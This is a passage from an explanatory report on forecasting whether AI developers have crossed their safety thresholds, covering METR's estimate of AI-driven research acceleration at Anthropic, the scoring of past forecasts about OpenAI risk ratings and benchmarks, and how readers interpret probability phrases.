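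The result also depends on how METR analyses the data. The factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across its alternative choices. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets 1.4, which it suggests could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. A forecaster who weights the 1.4 estimate at 30% and the 1.9 estimate at 70%, with the same spread around each, gets a probability of 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 37% ≈ 26%.

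The index is also limited to tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic may be improving faster on those than on research that takes judgement, and testing more models would not reveal the difference because every model takes the same kind of test. METR mentions this as one reason its estimate could be too high, but also notes signs that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, which would make the estimate too low.

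The choice of baseline may be the biggest difficulty. METR compared the past year with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and concedes that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. The policy's baseline is instead Anthropic's fastest extended progress without AI. If that was 15% faster than METR's average, the factor falls from 1.9 to 1.9/1.15 ≈ 1.65, and the chance of a factor of at least 2 falls to about 12%. But AI was already helping a little by 2025. If progress without that help would have been 10% slower than the average, the factor relative to that slower rate is 1.9/0.9 ≈ 2.1, and the chance rises to 63%.

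The late-2025 speed-up makes this worse. Both Anthropic and METR think that causes other than AI contributed a lot to it. If so, and if the speed-up lasted long enough to count as extended progress, the faster pace of late 2025 arguably belongs in the baseline. AI would then have to produce a larger acceleration than METR's comparison suggests.

A doubling is also only one of the policy's conditions. Suppose a forecaster gives a doubling a 45% chance. If it has happened, she gives a 95% chance that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if both are true, an 85% chance that more acceleration is likely to follow. Her probability for all three is 0.45 × 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 36%. The 85% could easily be higher or lower. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks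 several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that finding.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report a far larger effect than the index shows. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, the figure was about half that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median answer for Mythos Preview was about four times as much output.

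METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort and one person's gain doesn't translate into the same gain for the company. The three results also come from different groups, questions and models, so the rise from 4 to 12 does not establish a trend. But they suggest that staff find each new model more useful than the previous one, which weakly supports the view that the acceleration is still growing.

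Records of code are less subjective but no easier to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold increase implies for a researcher's total output if each line is as good and as concise as before. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled that output. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

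Even if Kwa is right, an uplift of 2 for each researcher doesn't establish that the pace of progress has doubled. Progress also depends on computing power, and researchers who try twice as many ideas will probably try some worse ones. The surveys and the code make it more believable that AI is behind much of the acceleration, but they are weak evidence on whether the factor is 1.7 or 2.1.

### Disagreement among people who saw the data

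Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold, although METR found a crossing plausible. For October, most of the METR staff on the project settled on a factor of about 2. In its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the team remained very uncertain and still disagreed.

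Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. The blog thezvi quotes her as writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the assessment and the company's policy. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

These people disagree less than it might seem. With a factor near 2, a small disagreement about the baseline is enough to move someone from a 40% chance of a crossing, which they would call "probably not yet", to 60%, which they would call "probably yes". Several estimates of about 2 are also not independent confirmations, because the people who made them worked from the same internal data, and METR relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers who helped to collect and analyse it.

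According to thezvi, METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration, because returns to research tend to diminish and progress had depended on growing compute. They still arrived at a factor of 2, so they had probably seen fairly strong evidence.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

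McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, since the best evidence of an acceleration often reveals how to achieve one. But it also leaves Anthropic, whose threshold is in question, to decide how much of the evidence outsiders can see.

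An outside forecaster has to decide how much METR's verdict should change the probability she gets from the published numbers. Suppose she starts from the 37% and thinks that METR, having seen the hidden evidence, would be 1.5 times as likely to conclude "about twice" if the factor is at least 2 as it would be if the factor is lower. Her probability rises to 47%. If she uses 3 times instead, it rises to 64%. But METR's verdict rests partly on the 1.9 she has already used, so the larger adjustment probably counts the same evidence twice. METR also notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is another reason to stay near the smaller adjustment.

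The chance that Anthropic had actually doubled its pace by October is probably between 35% and 55%. Someone with a firm view about the baseline could put it well outside that range.

METR may be able to say more in future. Under a separate arrangement that Anthropic announced in October, six METR employees have roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company can't veto their findings. Anthropic can still demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to those in public.

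### Should expected models count?

Anthropic did not need to settle whether the factor was 1.9 or 2.1, because its policy allows it to act on what it expects. This is sensible because a benchmark score measures a model that researchers have already built, so by the time the scores show a faster trend, the research behind it sped up months ago. Anthropic had already admitted that it once noticed an acceleration only after the fact.

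An average over a year can also hide a rising pace. If the factor rose steadily from 1.4 in October 2025 to 2.4 in October 2026, its average over the year would be 1.9. A company that waited for the average to reach 2 would act well after its actual pace had passed 2. METR says it may be underestimating the acceleration, partly because some growth rates have recently increased.

When Anthropic should start preparing also depends on how much worse it is to start too late than too early. Anthropic plans to record all critical activity in AI development once it reaches the threshold, which it calls "eyes on everything", and to have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. These measures take time to build. If starting them too late is four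 times as bad as starting them too early, Anthropic should start once the probability of meeting the threshold passes 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. The two curves give probabilities of 37% and 56%, both above 20%, so the choice between them would not affect the decision.

The main argument against is that nobody outside Anthropic can check a determination of this kind. Zinner observes that Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and that its redactions also cover the forecasts METR saw. Suppose Anthropic's staff expect an acceleration factor of 2.3 by the spring, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the log scale. The chance of a factor of at least 2 is then 71%, compared with 37% for the observed trend, even though nobody has measured anything new. An outsider who doubts the 2.3 can't test it until the spring.

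Incentives can also bias expectations more easily than measurements. Anthropic made the determination while preparing to sell shares. A company in that position has a reason to disclose a known risk, and it may also benefit if investors believe that its research is about to speed up. Nothing suggests that either motive was decisive, and METR's independent estimate makes the determination look reasonable. Without METR's report, though, a sceptic would have had little evidence to check it against.

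A better version of the rule would keep the early trigger and require the company to write down its forecast. Anthropic could publish the factor it expects for its models six months ahead, with a range, or deposit the figure with METR if it is too sensitive to publish. Others could later score the forecast, and determinations based on expectations would become more or less credible depending on that record. On 10 November, Anthropic wrote only that it was still assessing the data and their implications, and that further reports would follow.

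### What the 2025 pilot expected

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published a pilot survey on the same subject. They asked how likely a more extreme acceleration was by 2029, with three years of progress happening in a single year. The median expert put the chance at about 20%, and the median superforecaster at about 8%.

A doubling in 2026 doesn't show that either group was wrong. The curve fitted to METR's interval, centred on 1.9, gives only a 0.2% chance that the factor has already reached 3. If a forecaster reads METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as an 80% interval, the chance is 10%. The pilot concerned AI progress in general, whereas METR's assessment covers one company. METR obtained a factor of 1.4 with every developer's models, which suggests that the field as a whole may have sped up much less.

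The news should still raise the forecasts. If the factor was close to 1 in mid-2025 and is close to 2 now, it has to rise by only another 50% to reach 3, with about two years left. The superforecasters' 8% therefore looks too low, unless they had good reason to expect the acceleration to stall. The sample is small, though, and the experts' 20% may have been sensible given what anyone could know at the time.

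### FutureSearch's 78%

After the 10 November filing, FutureSearch forecast a 78% chance of a formal determination by 21 May 2027. Its question was still open because Anthropic had not named a model in its determination. Either a formal public statement that a model has crossed one of Anthropic's next-tier thresholds or the activation of equivalent safeguards would resolve the question as yes.

FutureSearch thinks that if the answer is yes, the most likely reason will be an announcement about safeguards. In its published roadmap, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive monitoring of its internal development by 1 January 2027 and a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January. The risk report expected around February could then confirm that the measures are in force. Anthropic is less likely to state that a particular model has crossed the threshold, because it increasingly assesses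 research acceleration for the company as a whole.

For illustration, the 78% could combine a 70% chance that Anthropic announces qualifying safeguards in time with a 25% chance of a qualifying statement about a model if it doesn't. The total is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25 ≈ 78%. The figure is therefore mostly a forecast of what Anthropic will build and how it will describe it. It is not the probability that the pace of progress will have doubled by May, since the pace could double without any qualifying statement.

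A forecaster can also use the roadmap dates to decide when to revise the figure. If 55 of the 78 percentage points are for announcements before 1 March and none has come by then, 23 points remain for a later announcement and 22 for no announcement at all, so the chance falls to 23/45 ≈ 51%. Anthropic might settle the question sooner. On 5 November, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on how fast the company is progressing and where it stands against the policy. If Anthropic states there that a named model has crossed the threshold, the question will resolve as yes.

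## How accurate have forecasts of this kind been?

Few forecasts about developers' safety thresholds have reached their deadlines. The largest scored set comes from AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI. In the winter of 2024–25, its staff ran an eleven-question survey about what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Four of the questions were about whether OpenAI would report a higher level of risk for its models.

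### Four questions about OpenAI

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) ran the survey reported in *AI 2025 Forecasts* from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. They promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks, and had 421 respondents after filtering the data. Every question was optional.

Epoch AI, which worked with the organisers on the results, reports that 73% of the group said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

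The four questions used the risk levels in OpenAI's first framework, which ran from Low through Medium and High to Critical.

| Risk area | Level at the start | Level asked about | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium | High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |
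| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes |

The two write-ups give different starting levels. Binksmith and colleagues list CBRN as Low and cybersecurity as Medium, while Epoch AI lists the reverse. OpenAI's documents fit Epoch AI's version. OpenAI (2025) rated o3-mini Medium for CBRN and Low for cybersecurity in the model's system card, dated 31 January 2025. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February, describes deep research as the first model rated Medium in cybersecurity, so no earlier model can have had that rating. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* gives the same levels as Epoch AI for the o1 models, which came out before the survey. If CBRN had started at Low, as Binksmith and colleagues have it, a "yes" would have required a rise of two levels, and 30% would have been a bold forecast.

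OpenAI gave o3-mini its first Medium rating for autonomy 11 days after the survey closed, and the cybersecurity rating for deep research came 25 days after that. Respondents were forecasting a whole year, but two of the three positive outcomes came within about five weeks, so those questions mostly tested whether people knew how close OpenAI already was to those ratings.

The CBRN question was much harder to settle. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve it as ambiguous, because OpenAI's new framework tracked only biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that the first models released under that framework did not reach High in any category. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. The question eventually resolved yes, and Epoch AI adds that a later model, GPT-5.2, seems to have met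 the old definition. A stricter referee could have ruled that OpenAI's precaution, taken under a new category, did not count as a reported score of High under the old one.

### What three outcomes are worth

The Brier scores of the three medians are (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 for cybersecurity, (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 for CBRN and (0.65 − 1)² ≈ 0.12 for autonomy. Their mean is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a person would get by always saying 50%.

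This apparently poor result depends on the disputed ruling on the CBRN question. With the same forecasts, the mean would have been 0.14 if the organisers had declared the question void and 0.12 if they had resolved it as no.

Even if we accept the ruling, a score of 0.26 is ordinary for a good forecaster. If 60%, 30% and 65% were exactly the right probabilities and the three questions were independent, the expected Brier score would be 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.08. All three events would happen 12% of the time.

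The three outcomes were not independent, because one company tested closely related models in the same year and one internal group recommended all the ratings. In the one-factor model used earlier for several developers, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of all three occurring to about 22%. At that correlation, the three outcomes provide about as much information as two independent ones, or a little less.

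Dependence between the questions can also make bold forecasters look better than they are. Someone who had answered 90% to all three questions would have scored 0.01, but the same answers would have scored 0.81 in a year when OpenAI raised none of its ratings. Her answers would have amounted to a single prediction of a fast year, and we would learn little about her calibration from its success.

It takes a long record to tell whether forecasts this close to 50% are any good. Even if the medians were perfectly calibrated, their expected advantage over always saying 50% would be only 0.024. That advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 145 independent questions of the same kind. Nobody has scored nearly that many forecasts about developers' thresholds.

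### Why respondents doubted the biological question

Under OpenAI's old definition, a model could reach High for CBRN either by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by giving people with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, meaningfully better help in creating a known kind of threat. Some respondents explained their answers, and many of them argued that truly novel threats would be hard for a model to develop. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but a model could reach High by the second route alone.

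This mistake is easy to make when a threshold contains the word "or". A forecaster who gives 5% to a novel threat and 30% to useful help for beginners should give at least 30% to either one occurring, however much she doubts the first.

Respondents also doubted the second route, because they did not expect models to help non-experts much. Epoch AI says they were wrong. We know for certain only that OpenAI decided it could no longer treat its models as below High. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 found no clear benefit to novices on its main outcome, so respondents may have been partly right about how much models help non-experts, even though they were wrong about the rating.

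A third possible reason is that respondents thought OpenAI would avoid reporting a higher level because doing so would invite scrutiny. Epoch AI gives this less weight, because the same suspicion should have lowered the forecasts for the other risk areas. Still, forecasters have to predict what developers will decide as well as what their models can do. In the biological cases of 2025, developers took precautions before they had proved the danger, and anyone who expected them to wait for proof would have forecast too low.

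Forecasters on Metaculus thought a rise somewhat more likely than the survey's median respondent did. On *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), which used the survey's question, nine forecasters at one point gave it a 40% chance, with a range of 25% to 65%.

### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern

The same respondents forecast benchmark scores more accurately. Five of the questions asked for the best score any AI would reach by the end of 2025.

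| Benchmark | Score given at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a strong reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

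On average, the median forecast was about 90% of the actual improvement. The forecasts were well short on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The overshoot may have more to do with the test than with progress in AI. Between them, all the models Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench Verified had solved 87% of the problems, so the median respondent was expecting one model to solve more than all of those models together.

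Part of the Cybench error came from the survey. Respondents saw a starting score of 35%, but the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for o1. The organisers did not know this when they wrote the question. Epoch AI also found that some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend, and that others expected developers not to disclose high cybersecurity scores.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out when the survey responses were combined. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, with a reported score of about 24% when the previous best was 2%. People who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast below 24% for the end of 2025, which o3's reported score had already passed before the year began. People who answered afterwards overreacted, and their median was about 10% too high.

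Respondents could also give an 80% credible interval for each result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 valid intervals contained the result. This is only limited evidence of good calibration, because all the intervals were for the same five results. Coverage ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and one more surprise like Cybench would have noticeably lowered the average.

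On the two remaining questions, respondents underestimated AI revenue and overestimated public concern. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained that figure. An outdated baseline again explains some of the error, because the organisers had given $4.7 billion when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents multiplied the baseline by two or three, and even three times the correct baseline is only $19.2 billion. On public concern, the median respondent thought that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

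Forecasters usually came close when they had a good trend and an unambiguous scale. They did worse when the outcome depended on customers, the public or a company's decision. Threshold forecasts involve both kinds of question, so forecasters who did well on benchmarks won't necessarily do well on thresholds.

### What individual forecasters add

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, scored her own answers on Planned Obsolescence. She judged that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark progress and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she had forecast at about $17 billion. She overestimated every benchmark except FrontierMath, for which she had registered her forecast about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She called her forecasts on OpenAI's risk levels "fine".

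A high rank therefore didn't require her to get the direction of every error right. Rank also depended on when people answered. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives ranks for members of that organisation, which studies how AI might develop. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 people who answered before o3. Comparisons between forecasters need to account for what each could have known when they answered.

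Respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than other respondents. Their forecasts scored very slightly worse, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). A person's long-range view of AI is apparently a poor guide to how well they will forecast the next twelve months.

Cotra also forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, up from 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies a doubling about every five months. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by February, and she later published a post titled "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)". Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was roughly 40, so a result well above 24 hours would not necessarily mean that she was badly calibrated.

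Her predictions about particular tasks are harder to score. *Planned Obsolescence* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will probably be able to generate a decent visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt. In *Hurtling through 2026*, two AI models judge that this has probably happened early, based on commercial games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The author suspects most of those games needed more human work than the prediction allowed. Similar disputes arise over thresholds that a developer has defined only in words.

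### Biological experts and the 2026 panel

Lack of expertise may not fully explain the survey respondents' doubts about biology. They were mostly junior people with strong views about AI, but specialists made a similar mistake. In a Forecasting Research Institute study of AI-enabled biological risk, experts and superforecasters expected a capability to arrive later than the date when researchers measured it. Epoch AI says that superforecasters and biology experts "drastically" underestimated how much AI would help.

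That is good evidence that experts in biology can fail to foresee progress in AI. It is weaker evidence about the danger, because a model can reach a given score on a test some time before it makes a novice more likely to succeed in a laboratory. A forecaster should therefore raise her estimate of the next model's score by more than her estimate of the harm.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the members as leading AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, the institute asked for forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest reported at that point was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median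 forecasts as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for members of the public.

The experts expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months. That is 1.2 doublings, or one about every seven months, which is close to METR's average since 2019. At the more recent pace of one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of December.

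METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, before the survey had closed, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. A model's 80% horizon has usually been between an eighth and a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. (A quarter was typical of older models, while Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, an eighth of its estimated 12.) That range would put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at two to four hours, so it had already covered at least a quarter of the distance from 1.5 hours to the experts' December figure of 3.4 hours, and may have passed that figure. With more than seven months left, the experts' figure looks too low.

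It is too early to score the panel on this forecast. The year isn't over, and METR expanded its set of tasks in November, which may change the values for existing models as well as new ones. The choice of fitted curve can also double a recent model's 80% horizon, nearly as large a change as the whole increase the experts predicted.

The panel's longer forecasts look even more cautious. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. From 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, 8 hours is only another 1.2 doublings away, so the experts' date implies that each doubling would take more than two years. They might have had a specific obstacle in mind, such as a shortage of computing power, but the trend alone is no reason to expect such a sharp slowdown.

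### Do forecasters systematically underestimate?

The examples so far suggest, but don't establish, that forecasters generally underestimate AI progress. Respondents to the 2025 survey were far more confident in rapid AI progress than most people, yet they still underestimated revenue, Cybench, OSWorld and OpenAI's CBRN rating. Biology specialists underestimated a capability in their own field, and the 2026 panel's forecasts of time horizons will probably prove too low.

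Many forecasts were too high or close to right. The survey's medians were too high on SWE-bench Verified, three times too high on public concern and almost exactly right on RE-Bench. On FrontierMath, respondents who had seen o3 gave forecasts that were too high. Cotra overestimated scores on most of the benchmarks. Manifold traders gave a 6% chance that Anthropic would announce an ASL-4 model in 2025, and it announced none. The forecasting blog that extrapolated time horizons to biological weapons gave a median date of late 2026 for substantial help to experts, but in November Anthropic's newest released model was still below the company's comparable threshold.

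Counting the errors doesn't settle it either. Seven of the survey's questions asked for a number, and the median forecast was below the result on five of them, two of those only slightly. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, there would have been a 23% chance of at least five of the seven being too low. The three questions about OpenAI can't simply be added to the count, because any probability under 100% counts as too low if the event happens.

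A better test of those three is to compare two explanations, one in which the medians were right and one in which the true odds were twice what respondents thought. The second would make the probabilities 75%, 46% and 79%. If the outcomes were independent, three positive results had a 12% chance under the first explanation and a 27% chance under the second, a ratio of 2.3. If the outcomes were as dependent as possible, the chances were 30% and 46%, a ratio of 1.5. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should now give a probability of 61% to 70% to the second, in which forecasters underestimate. This shift is modest, and it is smaller still if the CBRN result is in doubt.

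The choice of questions also biases the record. Organisers pick benchmarks on which AI is improving but still has room to improve, and thresholds that people think a developer might soon cross. AI Digest, for example, asked whether OpenAI's risk ratings would rise and had no reason to ask whether they would fall. Nobody asks forecasters about the many abilities that have hardly changed. People also repeat strikingly wrong forecasts more often than unremarkable correct ones, so a reader who collects examples from articles about AI will find underestimates over-represented.

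Selection can work in the opposite direction when forecasters grade themselves. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* checks a detailed scenario of fast AI progress against events. It rates as seemingly correct the prediction that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants but struggle to get people to use them widely. The prediction was reasonable and specific enough to be wrong, but the group that made it also graded it, and nobody had attached a probability to it.

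A deeper problem is that a single surprise can make several forecasts wrong. New training methods for reasoning improved mathematics, coding and computer security at around the same time, and stronger models probably helped revenue as well. Forecasters who underestimated those methods at the end of 2024 were therefore likely to be too low on several questions. Binksmith and colleagues found that most of the survey's answers were positively correlated, so a respondent who was optimistic about one indicator tended to be optimistic about the others. In effect, the eleven questions were largely about whether 2025 would be a fast year for AI. Because it was, most forecasts look slightly too low.

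Some correction is still justified. Forecasters who know the recent trend but predict a much slower pace, as the 2026 panel did, should have a specific reason. Outdated starting figures also lowered estimates on at least two of the survey's questions. Both faults are easy to check for. But adding a fixed amount to every forecast, on the theory that people always underestimate AI, would have increased the errors on SWE-bench Verified and public concern.

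The organisers opened a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January and covers benchmarks, revenue, AI's effect on productivity and public opinion. Most of those forecasts can't be scored until the year ends. They will provide a second year of evidence, but if 2026 is also unusually fast, it will still be hard to tell a lasting bias from two fast years in a row. Forecasts made before a slow year would be a much better test.

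## How should the probability be stated and used?

Even a well-calibrated forecast can mislead readers who take it to mean a different probability from the one the forecaster meant. AI developers mostly state their conclusions about thresholds in words, such as "low risk" or "cannot rule out". Much of the research on how people interpret such phrases comes from climate science.

### How readers interpret "likely" and "unlikely"

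The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines "likely" in its reports as a probability above 66%, "very likely" as above 90%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the phrases that way. They asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and estimate the probability each phrase was meant to convey. One group saw only the words, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

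In the two groups without ranges in the text, 53% of estimates fell outside the IPCC's definitions, although half of these people could look the definitions up. With the ranges in the text, the figure was 41%. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Without the ranges, the median reading was 33% for "unlikely" and also 33% for "very unlikely". (Three of the six sentences with these phrases contained a second negative, as in "very unlikely that heat waves will not continue", so grammar may explain some of the confusion.)

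*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's probability phrases as closer to 50% than intended, and printing the numerical ranges helped again. Budescu attributes part of the mismatch to the IPCC's definitions, because people use "very likely" for probabilities well below 90%. Even when he and his colleagues redrew the boundaries to fit how Americans use the words, only about 40% of British and Australian readings matched, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions.

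If people read developers' statements in the same way, a warning that a crossing is "very likely" and a reassurance that one is "very unlikely" will both sound weaker than the developer meant.

### Two official scales

A 2015 directive from the Director of National Intelligence also set a fixed scale for US intelligence agencies. Its ranges don't overlap. "Likely" runs from 55% to 80%, and "very likely" from 80% to 95%. On the IPCC's scale, by contrast, a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". This table gives the most specific phrase on each scale.

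| Probability | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance |
| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely |
| 97% | Very likely | Almost certain |

The scales disagree in every row, so a developer that adopts one has to say which. Neither is much use for safety requirements. The US scale stops at 1%, and the IPCC's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below that, so a failure rate of 1 in 200 gets the same description as 1 in a million.

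Budescu recommends keeping probability words but always printing a numerical range beside them. Authors who know more could then narrow the range, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)". This would suit a threshold forecast, although most of the information would be in the numbers.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A developer may worry that giving a range will make it look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in several experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a statistic, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some saw only the estimate, while others also saw either a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

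Average trust in the number was 4.52 without any caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Trust in the writers of the report was about the same with the range as without it (4.58 and 4.55), but the verbal caveat lowered it to 4.19. A second experiment confirmed the results for trust in the number but found no significant loss of trust in the source.

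Those statistics described the present, while a threshold forecast is usually about the future. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) first surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about COVID-19 hospital figures. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source. They then showed 2,309 people in the UK either current or projected deaths, and the range had little effect in either case. Unquantified caveats again lowered trust more than ranges did. However, Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a range for projected deaths reduced people's trust in scientists.

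None of these experiments involved AI companies, whose readers may be more suspicious, and they tested ranges for quantities such as deaths, not for probabilities. Still, they give a developer little reason to write "this is uncertain" instead of a number, since the vague caveat seems to reduce trust more and gives the reader less information.

### What developers' phrases leave open

"Cannot rule out" sets a lower bound on a probability but no upper bound. If a developer rules out a threshold crossing only when it is 95% sure that none has occurred, the phrase covers every probability above 5%. OpenAI used it about Astra and classified the model as Critical 25 days later. Anthropic said much the same about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and more than a year later Anterola and colleagues still listed that determination as provisional and precautionary.

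The phrase can also reflect a lack of testing. After ten clean trials, a developer can't rule out a failure rate of 25%, even if the true rate is zero. A reader therefore can't tell whether the developer found something alarming or did very little testing. OpenAI's statement that it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached High in biology is similarly unclear, since it is compatible with a probability of 10% or 90%.

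Developers and reviewers who call a risk "low" usually don't say whether they mean per model or per year. METR agreed in November that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but a low risk per model is different from a low risk per year. If each model carries an independent 1% risk and a company releases ten a year, the annual risk is nearly 10%. "Low" can also describe either the probability of harm alone or the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. "Very low" means only that the risk is smaller than "low", which could be half as large or a thousandth as large. For a harm that could kill thousands of people, the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 could easily decide whether a release is acceptable.

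Anthropic called its assessment that Mythos 5.2 had not met the research-acceleration threshold "uncertain". The company presumably thought the model was less likely than not to have met it, but that could mean any probability from a few per cent to nearly 50%. The right precautions at 5% may be quite different from those at 45%.

Sometimes the doubt is about the wording of the threshold rather than the model. Anterola and colleagues describe an example from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic concedes in the card that many models already do so on a very literal reading, but concludes that Opus 4.7 does not cross the threshold. More testing would not settle this kind of disagreement. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to separate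 ambiguity about an event from uncertainty about whether it will happen. A developer could do this by giving two probabilities that a model crosses the threshold, perhaps 90% under the literal wording and 10% under the intended meaning.

A precise number can also be very uncertain. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts write biological protocols, Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied scores by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and that Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the 1.97 may be statistically indistinguishable from 1.7 or 2.3.

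Regulation does not yet force developers to be more precise. The European Union's Code of Practice asks the most advanced developers to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define them.

### How the question changes the number

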